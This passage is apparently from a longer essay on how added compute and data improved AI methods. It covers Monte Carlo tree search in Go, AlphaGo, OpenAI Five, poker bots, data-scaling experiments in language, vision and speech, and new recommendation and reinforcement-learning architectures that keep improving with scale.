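Bernd Bruegmann had circulated a different idea in 1993. His program, Gobble, judged a move by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. This avoids having to judge unfinished positions, since the rules decide who has won a finished game. But Gobble played far worse than the hand-built programs and only slightly better than a beginner. Couëtoux and colleagues write that few people followed up on the idea for several years.

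The missing part was a search tree, which Rémi Coulom added in 2006 in a program called Crazy Stone. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a tree of positions in memory. For each move in the tree, it records how many simulated games included that move and how many of them the player making it won. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. *Select.* Starting from the current position, it follows the tree downwards, taking the move with the highest score at each point.
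2. *Expand.* When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. *Simulate.* It plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. *Update.* It adds the result to the record of every move on the path through the tree.

It then usually plays the move it has tried most often. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a widely used formula for the score in the same year:

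score = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those games it won, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried.

Suppose c is 1 and a position has only two moves. Move A has won 36 of 60 simulations and move B has won 5 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, and B scores 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15, so the program tries B next. If B then loses six times in a row, its score drops to 0.83 and the program goes back to A. The program uses most of its compute on the promising moves but never stops trying the others.

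More simulations help partly because they make the averages more reliable. With 100 random games, the estimated chance of winning an even position is typically off by 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 games by half a point. But that benefit runs out quickly, because the average only measures how well random players would do from that position. The estimates keep improving because the tree also grows. The program chooses good moves within the tree, so a larger tree makes more of each simulated game sensible play.

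Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that their version of Monte Carlo tree search settles on the best move if given unlimited simulations. In practice, the method succeeded because it got better within the number of simulations that ordinary computers could run. The proof doesn't explain that success, since an exhaustive search would also play perfectly if it could reach the end of every game.

### What a doubling was worth

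Couëtoux and colleagues report how often MoGo, one of the first strong programs of this kind, beat a copy of itself that ran half as many simulations. The table adds the equivalent Elo gains, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Simulations per move before doubling | Wins on a 9×9 board | Elo gain | Wins on a 19×19 board | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 160 | 90.5% | 390 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 140 | 84.5% | 290 |
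| 16,000 | 66.5% | 120 | 80.2% | 240 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 80 | 58.5% | 60 |

The first few doublings of simulations on the full board helped MoGo more than an extra ply had helped Belle. Matches between copies of one program can exaggerate such gains, but MoGo also improved against other opponents. Gelly and Silver report that its rating on a public server for 9×9 Go rose from 1960 to 2110 when they raised the simulations from 3,000 to 10,000 per move, a gain of about 90 points per doubling.

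Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Go programmer, writes in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that with a new kind of search, a Go program's strength "scaled with hardware" for the first time. Hand-built programs were rated about 1800 on small boards in 2006, and MoGo and Crazy Stone reached 2500 a year later. The Many Faces of Go, one of the older programs, rose from 1800 to 2700 by 2010, after its existing knowledge was combined with the new search. On the full board, MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap in 2008, and by 2012 Zen could do so with four stones.

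The last row of the table shows the method beginning to saturate. In 2013 Shih-Chieh Huang and Martin Müller tested most of the leading programs on positions containing several separate fights. According to a summary by Couëtoux and colleagues, each fight was simple, but together they were too deep for a search of the whole board, and very few programs did well.

Suppose a Go player needs two groups of stones to survive in order to win, and each group is safe if the player answers every attack correctly. If random play keeps each group alive in 60 percent of simulations, both survive in only 36 percent, and the program rates a won game as a probable loss. A larger search tree could find the right answers, but the moves of the two fights can be interleaved in an enormous number of ways. Races to capture cause a similar problem. A player who has to fill eight points can do it in 40,320 different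 orders, and the program spends time comparing them even when they are all equivalent.

Couëtoux and colleagues concluded that more computing power did not help in such positions. They thought the main bottleneck was still "the encoding of human expertise", as it had been for the older programs. Feigenbaum had made a similar claim about AI in general in 1977. Couëtoux and colleagues were right about the programs of 2013, but within about two years a program that learned its expertise had beaten a professional.

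### A forecast with the right date and the wrong method

In the 2007 article, Hsu predicted that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years using the brute force that had worked for Deep Blue. He noted that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force and compared them to the chess experts of 40 years earlier.

Hsu planned to search 12 plies ahead, as Deep Blue had done. Stronger pruning would keep the search tree manageable, and the program would store its conclusions about which groups were safe and reuse them elsewhere in the tree. He estimated that a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Combining 480 of them would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chips would give another factor of 100. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

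*Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force*, a reply to Hsu on the blog Numenware, argued that Hsu had badly underestimated the problem of evaluation. Working out whether a stone is safe can be as hard as the original problem, so an extra factor of a million might not be nearly enough. The blogger thought Monte Carlo methods were the most promising direction.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Hsu's prediction therefore came true a year before his deadline. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

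AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, one proposing moves and the other estimating who was winning. The networks were trained on records of human games and on games AlphaGo played against itself. They supplied the judgement that programmers had been unable to write by hand, and training them took a lot of compute. AlphaGo had won all but one of 495 games against other programs, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and became stronger than the original within 40 days.

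Hsu's success is modest evidence for forecasting from hardware trends. He was right that more compute would let programs master Go but wrong about the method, and a better method may have arrived in time only by luck. His own design might also have worked eventually, but the better method made it unnecessary to test.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map over about 45 minutes. A program that acts several times a second makes about 20,000 moves in a game, and the benefit of a decision may appear only minutes later. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to favour those that lead to reward. When thousands of actions come before each reward, it is hard to tell which ones led to it. Many researchers expected such games to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the program sets goals,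 such as capturing a tower, and another chooses the moves to reach them.

OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it seemed out of reach of existing algorithms, hoping the problem would force its researchers to invent better ones. They ended up using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an existing algorithm that improves a program through many small adjustments. In June 2018 OpenAI announced that its program, OpenAI Five, was beating amateur teams, with some restrictions on the game. It trained on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, and played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota against itself every day. In the latest run, a reward five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one. The longest such delay in the original PPO paper was half a second.

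In the announcement, the team acknowledged that researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that such long horizons would require fundamentally new advances. It now thought it had underestimated existing algorithms. Alex Irpan, a reinforcement-learning researcher writing that month, had also expected the problem to need more than PPO. He had thought that hardware and software contributed about equally to AI's abilities, but revised the split to 60–40 in favour of hardware.

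OpenAI Five lost to professionals that August. The team kept training it, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. By then it had played about 45,000 years of Dota. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the training compute at about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI attributed the change in results to eight times more training compute. It wrote that it had expected to need sophisticated new ideas, but "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

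OpenAI Five's results at the game Dota 2 don't show that more compute was enough on its own, because the team also made other changes. Over ten months, it altered the program more than 20 times, including its size and what it could observe, and carried over what the program had learned each time. Programmers also wrote fixed rules for buying equipment, limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters, and rewarded the program for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. An earlier one-against-one version learned about ten times more slowly, and levelled off for part of the run, when its reward depended only on winning or losing.

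Still, the researchers had predicted that a program would need hierarchical methods to plan over long periods, and OpenAI Five disproved this. One small incident shows how easy it is to stop training too early. A team member left a two-against-two version training while he was on holiday, to see how much the extra time would help. When he returned, it had learned to block the path of the game's minor soldiers, a skill the team had previously taught with a special reward.

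OpenAI said that most of its research effort went into reaching and using this scale with PPO, so a group that had only rented more computers might have seen much less improvement. Researchers have since used PPO to train language models too.

### Poker and the compute spent during play

In all these games, a developer can use compute to train a program beforehand or to run calculations during play. Testing one of these uses teaches the developer little about how much the other would help. Noam Brown found this in poker. He and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em in January 2017.

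Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus first computed a "blueprint", a complete strategy for a simplified version of the game. The blueprint was detailed for the early rounds but approximate for later ones, so when a hand reached a later round, Libratus computed a finer strategy for the rest of it during play. This is harder in poker than in chess because players can't see each other's cards, and how a player should bet with a strong hand depends on how they would have bet with a weak one. Libratus therefore couldn't solve the rest of the hand in isolation and had to make its new strategy fit the blueprint.

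According to Brown's thesis slides, training Libratus took 3 million core-hours and cost about $100,000, and it ran on 1,200 processor cores during play. In 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker, a harder game. Pluribus played on 28 cores and cost less than $150 to train, lower than Libratus by a factor of more than 600.

That factor doesn't measure how much search during play helped, because Brown had also improved the training algorithms. To measure that, one would have to run the same blueprint with and without search, then see how much extra training the version without search needed to catch up. Brown thought the lesson was general. In a 2023 interview with the AI company Imbue, he pointed out that researchers working on language models were scaling up training while the compute used for each answer stayed fixed. Language models have since improved a great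 deal by computing for longer before they answer.

### Which mistakes these were

Dota 2 is the clearest case in which researchers had not tried an existing algorithm at scale. The team's expectations changed when it ran that algorithm, PPO, with far more compute. In chess, the field had overlooked brute force, even though it was simple and feasible. Most researchers preferred selective search, which gained little from faster machines.

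Go programs lacked a method, and a rough calculation suggests that the field had overlooked it rather than lacked the hardware to use it. In 2007 MoGo ran between 20,000 and 300,000 simulations per move, with ten minutes for the whole game. If processors doubled in speed every two years, a computer in 1993, when Bruegmann circulated his idea, would have been about 130 times slower. With an hour per game, it could have run roughly 1,000 to 14,000 simulations per move. At 3,000, MoGo won 69 percent of its small-board games against GnuGo, a leading hand-built program, so the finished algorithm would probably have been competitive on small boards in 1993. The estimate ignores differences in memory and in the number of processors, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

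The neural networks in AlphaGo are harder to classify. By 1994, Nicol Schraudolph and two colleagues had trained a convolutional network to judge Go positions. Gelly and Silver note that after only 3,000 practice games it beat The Many Faces of Go, set to a low level, on a small board. The idea had been available for about 20 years before AlphaGo, but the very large networks that later succeeded became practical only with fast graphics chips. A Go programmer in the 1990s could therefore have pursued the right idea and still failed. Poker is also hard to classify, because searching during play required new mathematics as well as more compute, and it's hard to tell how much earlier someone could have worked out the mathematics.

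### What games leave out

A game program can produce its own data. OpenAI used a lot of compute to play 45,000 years of Dota, but nobody had to collect or label anything. When a simulator is this good, researchers who need more data only need more compute. A medical researcher with records from 500 patients can't get more records by running a computer for longer. OpenAI acknowledged that its method needed amounts of experience that can be impractical outside a simulation, although it had also trained a robot hand in simulation and then used it on real objects.

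Games also have exact scores. After a few thousand games, a programmer knows whether doubling the compute helped and by how much. Translations and scientific theories have no such score, and people may disagree about which of two is better. A researcher in those fields could double the compute and fail to notice that the results improved.

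## Experiments that add data to an unchanged method

A team that can't simulate its data can plot a learning curve before paying for more. It trains one unchanged method on larger and larger subsets of the data it already has, then checks whether accuracy is still rising at the largest subset.

The way the team draws the curve partly determines whether it seems to be climbing. Suppose accuracy rises by 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in data. Going from 100,000 examples to a million then adds 5 points, but the last 100,000 of those examples add only 0.2. On an ordinary axis, the curve seems to level off wherever the data ends. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold increase the same width, it is a straight line.

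### Choosing between words

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) set out to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft that used nearby words to choose between words people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Researchers had published many methods for this, all trained on less than a million words. Before inventing another, Banko and Brill decided to see how an existing one would perform with much more text. This was practical because any well-edited text already contains the right answers.

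In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill first plotted the learning curve of the best published method up to a million words on a linear axis. It looked as though only minor gains remained. They then collected a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, trained several methods on increasing amounts of it, and tested them on articles from the Wall Street Journal, which they had kept out of the training text.

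Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of training words, up to a billion words. The worst method, given about 20 million words, beat the best method given one million. The ranking of the methods also changed as data was added. One very simple program chose the candidate that had appeared most often in the training text between the words immediately before and after the gap. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Combining the votes of several methods, a popular way to improve accuracy, helped on small training sets but lowered accuracy on the largest.

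Researchers had therefore been comparing methods on too little text to predict which would do best with more. Banko and Brill noted that the average training set in papers at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora, an annual meeting on large text collections, was about the same size in 2000 as in 1995, although the web by then held more than 500 billion words. This is a clear case of untried scale, since existing methods improved as soon as someone gave them more text.

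But it was an unusually easy case, because the labels were free. Banko and Brill estimated that marking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would cost about $15 million. They assumed that a program would tag the words first and that people would then check each tag, taking 5.5 seconds on average at $10 an hour. Researchers who stayed with a million labelled words therefore had a practical reason. Developers of language models later avoided this expense by training the models to predict the next word, which any text supplies, but they now worry about running short of text.

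### A crude method with more text

The language models of the 2000s were mostly n-gram models, which estimate the chance of each word from the few words before it. A 5-gram model uses the previous four. Most five-word sequences never occur in the training text, even when they make sense, so the model needs a method, called smoothing, to estimate their chances. The standard method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, takes a little probability from the sequences that do occur and shares it among the others, giving more to words that follow many different words. "Francisco" is a common word but nearly always follows "San", so Kneser-Ney gives it little chance of appearing after anything else.

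Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, tried a much cruder method they called Stupid Backoff. If the sequence occurs in the training text, the program uses its relative frequency. If "a cup of" occurs 1,000 times and "a cup of tea" 200 times, "tea" scores 0.2. If the sequence never occurs, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence, and multiplies the result by 0.4. The scores don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities.

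Kneser-Ney gave better translations on smaller amounts of text, but with more text, Stupid Backoff came close to matching it. Stupid Backoff could also run on 2 trillion tokens, which took too much compute with Kneser-Ney at the time. Each doubling of news text raised the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, by about 0.5 points, compared with only about 0.15 points for general web text.

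This result shows that a method needing little compute can win for a while because it can use data that a better method can't yet handle. It doesn't show that data makes clever methods unnecessary, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. Engineers later made the better method practical. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) built a Kneser-Ney model from 975 billion tokens, and their large models improved translations by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

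The amount of text also determines how large a model is worth building. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, found that Kneser-Ney models trained on 100,000 words stopped improving beyond three-word sequences, while those trained on 280 million words continued to make small gains up to seven. A researcher with only the smaller collection would have had good reason to conclude that longer sequences don't help.

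Rankings later changed much more in translation. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) reproduces scores for English–Spanish systems trained on increasing amounts of translated text. Phrase-based systems piece together translations of short phrases, while neural systems use a neural network for the whole task. The middle column shows a phrase-based system that also had a large language model.

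| Translated text (English words) | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 193 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data, but needed between 96 and 193 million to overtake the phrase-based system with the large language model. So the better the older method is, the more data the new one needs before there is a reason to switch.

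### Object detectors that stopped improving

In computer vision, a team at the University of California, Irvine, and MIT found curves that really did go nearly flat. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, studied programs that find objects such as buses or faces in photographs. The leading programs of the time first reduced an image to HOG features, which record the directions of the edges in each small patch. They then slid a template, a grid of weights, across the image and looked for places where it matched. Because a bus looks different from the front and the side, a program could use a mixture of several templates:

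S(I) = the highest value of w_m · φ(I) + b_m over all templates m

Here φ(I) stands for the features of the image window, w_m for the weights of template m, and b_m for a number that makes that template more or less likely to win.

For 11 categories of object, the team collected 81,075 training examples, about ten times as many as the 6,167 in the standard PASCAL collection. People on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, drew boxes around the objects. The team also trained face detectors on up to 900 faces. For each category, it varied both the number of examples and the number of templates.

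Performance levelled off at around 10 templates with about 100 positive examples each. The curves were still rising slightly on a logarithmic axis, so Zhu and colleagues called this diminishing returns rather than true saturation. The distinction made little practical difference. If the steepest curve continued, the motorbike detector would need 10¹² examples of motorbikes to reach 95 percent on average precision, a measure that rewards finding every object without false alarms.

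It would be hasty to conclude from this that object detection had enough data, or that HOG features had reached their limit. Zhu and colleagues tested the second possibility by keeping the features and changing the model. A rigid face template fixes the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, whereas a part-based model has a small template for each part and lets the parts move, with a penalty for moving far. The part-based model is equivalent to a mixture of about 10²⁰ rigid templates that share their parts, including templates for arrangements that never occurred in training.

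| Face detector, all using HOG features | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Mixture of rigid templates | 76% |
| Parts that the program chose itself | 79% |
| Hand-marked parts, only in arrangements seen in training | 85% |
| Hand-marked parts, new arrangements allowed | 91% |

The best model needed fewer than 200 training faces. By extrapolation, the rigid templates would have needed about 10¹⁰ to match it. Much of the difference comes from the many rare shapes, because the rigid templates can recognise only shapes they have seen, while the best model can recombine parts to recognise new ones.

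The comparison somewhat overstates the method's gains, because the two best models also had extra data in the form of eyes, mouths and other landmarks that people had marked in the training pictures. Without those labels, parts raised face detection by only 3 points, though they raised bus detection from 56 to 63 percent. These smaller gains still show that neither the pictures nor the features had been limiting detection.

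Zhu and colleagues concluded that the field needed "better models" to make better use of "big data". Later work showed they were right, although the better models were neural networks that learned their own features rather than more elaborate part-based models.

A neural network can also be too small to keep improving with more data. Google's Open Images collection contains 14.6 million boxes that mark objects in photographs. Researchers trained two neural detectors on 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and all 14.6 million boxes. The smaller detector, with 14 million parameters, stopped improving at 1 million boxes, while the larger one, with 64 million, kept improving up to the full set. The two also differed in design, so size may not be the whole explanation. The smaller detector processed an image about 19 times faster, so many users had a good reason to choose it, and they would have been right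 to say that they had more than enough data.

In 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google used far more data, training networks on 300 million images before adapting them to particular vision tasks. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, and larger networks gained more from the full set. The template study, an early version of which appeared five years earlier, had found a flat curve, but for a different kind of program.

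### How many lifetimes of speech

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at 20/20 Speech, asked how much recorded speech a program would need to recognise words as well as a person. His paper *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003) started from results that Lori Lamel and colleagues had published for transcribing broadcast news. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

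| Hours of transcribed speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% |
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 33 | 20.7% |
| 67 | 19.1% |
| 123 | 18.0% |

Moore judged that errors fell in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, and he extended the line. He also estimated, from studies of families and some rough assumptions about adults, that people have heard about 1,000 hours of speech by age two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. With 10,000 hours, the programs would still get between 10 and 20 percent of words wrong. Getting close to zero errors would take 600,000 to 800,000 hours according to these results, and 3 to 10 million according to an earlier set. Across both sets, the estimates range from 4 to 70 lifetimes of listening.

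He concluded that collecting more speech would not be a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that the field needed methods that would change the slope of the line. Four years later, the review *Reaching over the gap* (Scharenborg, 2007) took the same view, describing recognition as levelling off below human performance. Following earlier authors, it added that a change of approach might be necessary even if it made recognition worse at first. Researchers should expect this initial drop when a new method starts out below the crossover.

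Moore's numbers are fragile, however, because the line in the table isn't straight. Each tenfold increase in speech lowers the error rate by about 8 points between 1 and 33 hours, but by fewer than 5 between 33 and 123. A line drawn from 33 to 123 hours reaches zero error at almost 800,000 hours, while a line drawn from 1 to 123 reaches it at about 35,000. No such line can continue forever, because it would eventually predict a negative error rate. If errors instead followed a power law that continued the trend from 33 to 123 hours, halving the error rate would take about 84,000 hours, and no amount of speech would bring it to zero.

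Later recognisers reached human performance on some tests after training on much less speech than Moore projected. In 2016 Microsoft researchers trained one on roughly 2,000 hours of speech, about what a three-year-old has heard by Moore's estimate, and it made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours, which is within Moore's range.

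Whisper doesn't confirm Moore's forecast, which was for nearly perfect transcription of one kind of speech in one language. Whisper covers nearly a hundred languages, was trained on online transcripts of uneven quality, and still makes mistakes. The Microsoft result is a fairer comparison, though still an imperfect one. Its tests used different recordings, and human transcribers got almost 6 percent of the words wrong, so matching them was easier than eliminating errors.

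Counting hours of speech also leaves out the text that recognisers use to learn which words tend to follow each other. In another of Lamel's experiments, where the program produced its own transcripts, increasing the speech from 27 to 135 hours lowered the error rate from 27.9 to 23.4 percent. Cutting the text from over a billion words to 1.8 million, with the speech held at 135 hours, raised the error rate to 37.4 percent. The additional text therefore reduced errors more than the additional speech did in that experiment, and people learn to understand spoken language without first reading a billion words.

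Moore's diagnosis has held up much better than his extrapolation. The recognisers of 2003 would have improved very slowly with more speech alone, and the field needed a different method. Scharenborg hoped that research on human listeners would supply one, but it came mainly from neural networks, which could make good use of the larger speech collections that Moore had warned against relying on.

### Checks for a flat curve

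A team with a flat curve can run several checks before deciding whether the method, the quality of the data or the task itself is limiting performance.

The easiest check is to compare a method's errors on its training examples with its errors on new ones. If it makes nearly as many mistakes on the training examples, it can't fit even those, and more examples will probably not help. If it does well on them but badly on new ones, it has learned their peculiarities, and more examples or better settings should help. Zhu and colleagues needed this check when their face detector got worse as they added faces. Its errors on a fixed set of training images kept falling, which suggested that it was fitting them too closely. The cause was a setting that balances accuracy on the training examples against simplicity. Each added face increased the total penalty for errors, so keeping the setting fixed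 gave simplicity less and less weight. When the team chose a new setting for each amount of data, the detector improved as they added faces.

Many standard detectors used the same setting for every category, regardless of how many examples the category had. Their users could have concluded that they had too much data when the problem was tuning. Experiments that add data to an unchanged method should therefore rerun the procedure that chose the method's settings.

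A team can also train a larger model on the same data. Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015), in *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, collected about 25,800 training examples of cars from several sources. A part-based detector with four components, each covering a different view, gained only 1 percent when they trained it on the whole set instead of a third of it. With the data fixed, performance rose steadily as they increased the number of components to 16. With 30 components, the detector performed worse than with four because it overfitted. Another method, which made a separate template from every training example, never levelled off, but it took about 10 minutes to process one image and was still less accurate.

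If the larger model does better, the smaller one was at least part of the limit. The team learns less if it does no better, because a different kind of model might still help. Zhu and colleagues soon stopped seeing gains from adding rigid templates, but they did get a gain from a different kind of model. Someone who had tried only adding templates would have wrongly ruled out the model as the problem.

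Experiments that add data also need to check the labels. Zhu and colleagues had all their horse pictures labelled twice and trained a detector only on the boxes that agreed. It did about as well as before, so careless labelling was not what limited it. Labelling did matter when Banko and Brill used programs to label text. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, then added examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 percent to 97.2 with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9 with 500 million. With a billion words of correct labels, it reached 98.8. Someone who saw only the results from program-labelled text might have concluded that accuracy could not improve further.

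Wrong labels do less damage when the mistakes vary from one example to the next, because such mistakes partly cancel out. About a fifth of the labels in Sun's 300 million images were wrong, and accuracy still rose. Programs that label their own training data do more damage because they repeat the same mistakes and leave out hard cases.

If people make far fewer errors than a machine given the same input, the machine's error rate is still above the Bayes risk, the lowest rate any method can attain. Moore relied on a 1997 comparison by Richard Lippmann, in which machines made about ten times as many word errors as human listeners. That was good evidence that a better method existed, though it couldn't show whether anyone would find it soon.

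Comparing a program with people is only useful if both have the same information. Banko and Brill sorted the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, an informative word was nearby but had never appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In 42 percent, the nearby words were not enough to decide. For example, one sentence began "The transportation and distribution departments evaluate weather reports", where the few words around "weather" would also allow "whether". A person who reads the whole sentence can easily tell which is right. These errors occurred because the program looked at too little of the sentence, which more data would not have changed.

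In some fields, including much of biology, nobody can do the task by eye, so researchers have no human performance to compare a program against. Even where they do, they can't assume it is the best possible, since a program may eventually do better.

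## Experiments that change the method and find new returns to scale

When one method's learning curve goes flat, a different method might still keep improving. Researchers can test this by changing the method and plotting the curve again for the same task and resource. Several groups have done this since 2022 and found gains where the older method had levelled off.

Their results could instead mean that the old method was badly tuned. The face detector tested by Zhu and colleagues, for example, got worse when trained on more faces until they adjusted one setting. The learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each batch of examples, can also need adjusting at a larger scale. A team with the wrong settings for that scale has still missed available gains, but it needs a few more runs rather than a new method.

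### Recommendation systems

Companies such as Meta use recommendation systems to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show people. For about a decade, the standard design was the deep learning recommendation model (DLRM), which estimates how likely a user is to click on an item. It looks up each category, such as a page the user has visited, in an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each one. A neural network then combines these lists with other facts, such as the user's age. The tables hold more than 90 percent of the model's parameters.

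In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a recommendation model at Meta on 5 million to 5 billion examples. They enlarged the model in four ways: more rows in the embedding tables, longer embeddings, wider final layers, and wider layers throughout. The loss fell as a power law toward a floor. More data and compute still reduced it, with scaling exponents of roughly 0.1 to 0.15, but more parameters made almost no difference. They concluded that adding parameters was "out of steam" for this architecture and that, until a better one emerged, the way to improve the model was to train it on more data.

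Ardalani and colleagues were less careful in the advice they drew from this conclusion. They told hardware designers, who work three to five years ahead, that there was no need to plan for larger models. This assumed that no better architecture would arrive in that time. They also expected, from experience with language models, that a new architecture would lower the curve without making it steeper.

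Within two years, two other teams at Meta had published architectures that kept improving with scale. A DLRM treats each recommendation as a separate example described by thousands of features, many of them made by hand, such as the user's past click rate on a topic. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, instead gave the network each user's history as one long sequence of items and actions, and trained it to predict what came next, much as a language model predicts the next word. With a long enough history and a large enough network, the model can learn from the history what the hand-made features summarised. A single pass over a history also trains many predictions at once, which keeps the compute needed for long histories manageable.

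The old design stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while the new one was still improving at 1.5 trillion. For the task of picking candidate items, the team fitted this line over a wide range of compute:

hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 × ln C

Here C is the training compute per day, and the hit rate is how often the right item is among the model's top 100 suggestions. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 4.5 percentage points to the hit rate, and the team counts half a point as a significant improvement. Zhai and colleagues describe the gains as a power law, but this fit is logarithmic. In a live test of the ranking model, a main measure of user engagement rose by 12.4 percent.

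Bad tuning is an unlikely explanation, because hundreds of people had worked on the old design for years. Zhai and colleagues also tried to scale it up with several networks for combining features, including Transformers. The old design might still do better at low compute because of its hand-made features, so the new design probably wins only above some level of compute.

A standard Transformer would not have worked on these sequences either, because its training repeatedly broke down in the ranking task, even at low learning rates. The team had to redesign attention, the part of a Transformer that weights earlier items by relevance. Standard attention scales these weights to add up to one, which hides how many relevant items a user has seen. That number indicates how strong the user's interest is. The new version keeps this information, and on long sequences it ran 5 to 15 times as fast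 as an efficient Transformer.

*Wukong* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) kept the click-prediction set-up but changed how the network combines features. Larger embedding tables store more about each feature but don't capture combinations, such as a certain kind of user watching a certain video genre at night. Each Wukong layer multiplies pairs of outputs from the layer below, so one layer captures pairs of features, two capture combinations of up to four, and i layers capture up to 2^i. On 146 billion examples from Meta, the loss improved by about 0.1 percent each time the team quadrupled the computation per example, over a hundredfold range. That gain is small, but the team treats 0.02 percent as significant on this data set.

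Zhang and colleagues also tried to scale up six older designs. Three levelled off, two became unstable during training and one ran out of memory. Levelling off is evidence of saturation, but instability and running out of memory are engineering problems that might be fixable. The team had looked for good settings in nearly 3,000 runs on a public data set, then used the best ones as a starting point on data with more than 30 times as many examples. Some of the older designs might have scaled better with settings tuned on the larger data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one by Zhai and colleagues. Still, other researchers had also struggled to scale recommenders. *FuXi-α* (2025), which describes a later design, cites reports of embedding collapse, in which enlarged embedding tables use only a few of their dimensions.

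### Deeper networks for reinforcement learning

By the early 2020s, language and image models could have hundreds of layers, but reinforcement-learning researchers mostly trained simulated robots using networks with two to five. Deeper networks had seldom helped. A common explanation was that a single reward after a long series of actions provides too little feedback to train a large network.

The learning method is another possible cause. Temporal-difference methods, the most common kind, train a network to predict future reward, and part of the target is the network's own prediction one step later. Errors in the predictions therefore get into the targets, and a larger network may fit those errors more closely.

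*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward prediction with a classification task. The program records its attempts in a simulator, and the network is given an action and has to pick out the situation that followed it from a set in which all the others come from different attempts. The network learns to place actions close to the situations they lead to, and the program chooses actions that are close to its goal. Every recorded attempt provides training examples, whether or not the program reached the goal. The team also used residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that signals survive many layers, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals at a steady size.

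Increasing the number of layers from 4 to as many as 64 improved performance 2 to 5 times on robot arm tasks, more than 20 times in long mazes, and more than 50 times on some humanoid tasks. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers in one maze and at 64 in another, so a researcher who doubled the depth from 4 to 8 in the second maze might have concluded that depth did not matter.

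When the team deepened networks trained with temporal-difference methods on the same tasks, performance stayed the same or got worse. Earlier groups had found the same limit, so poor tuning by one team probably isn't the whole explanation. The new method beat all the alternatives on eight of ten tasks, but in the humanoid mazes a temporal-difference method learned faster at first and finished with about the same performance.

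Two further experiments found changes that help only in combination. Training on larger batches of examples made little difference to the 4-layer network but helped the deep ones. The team also had one network collect experience while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow because it explored so little. In line with this, Wang and colleagues found little benefit from depth when the network learned from a fixed set of recordings.

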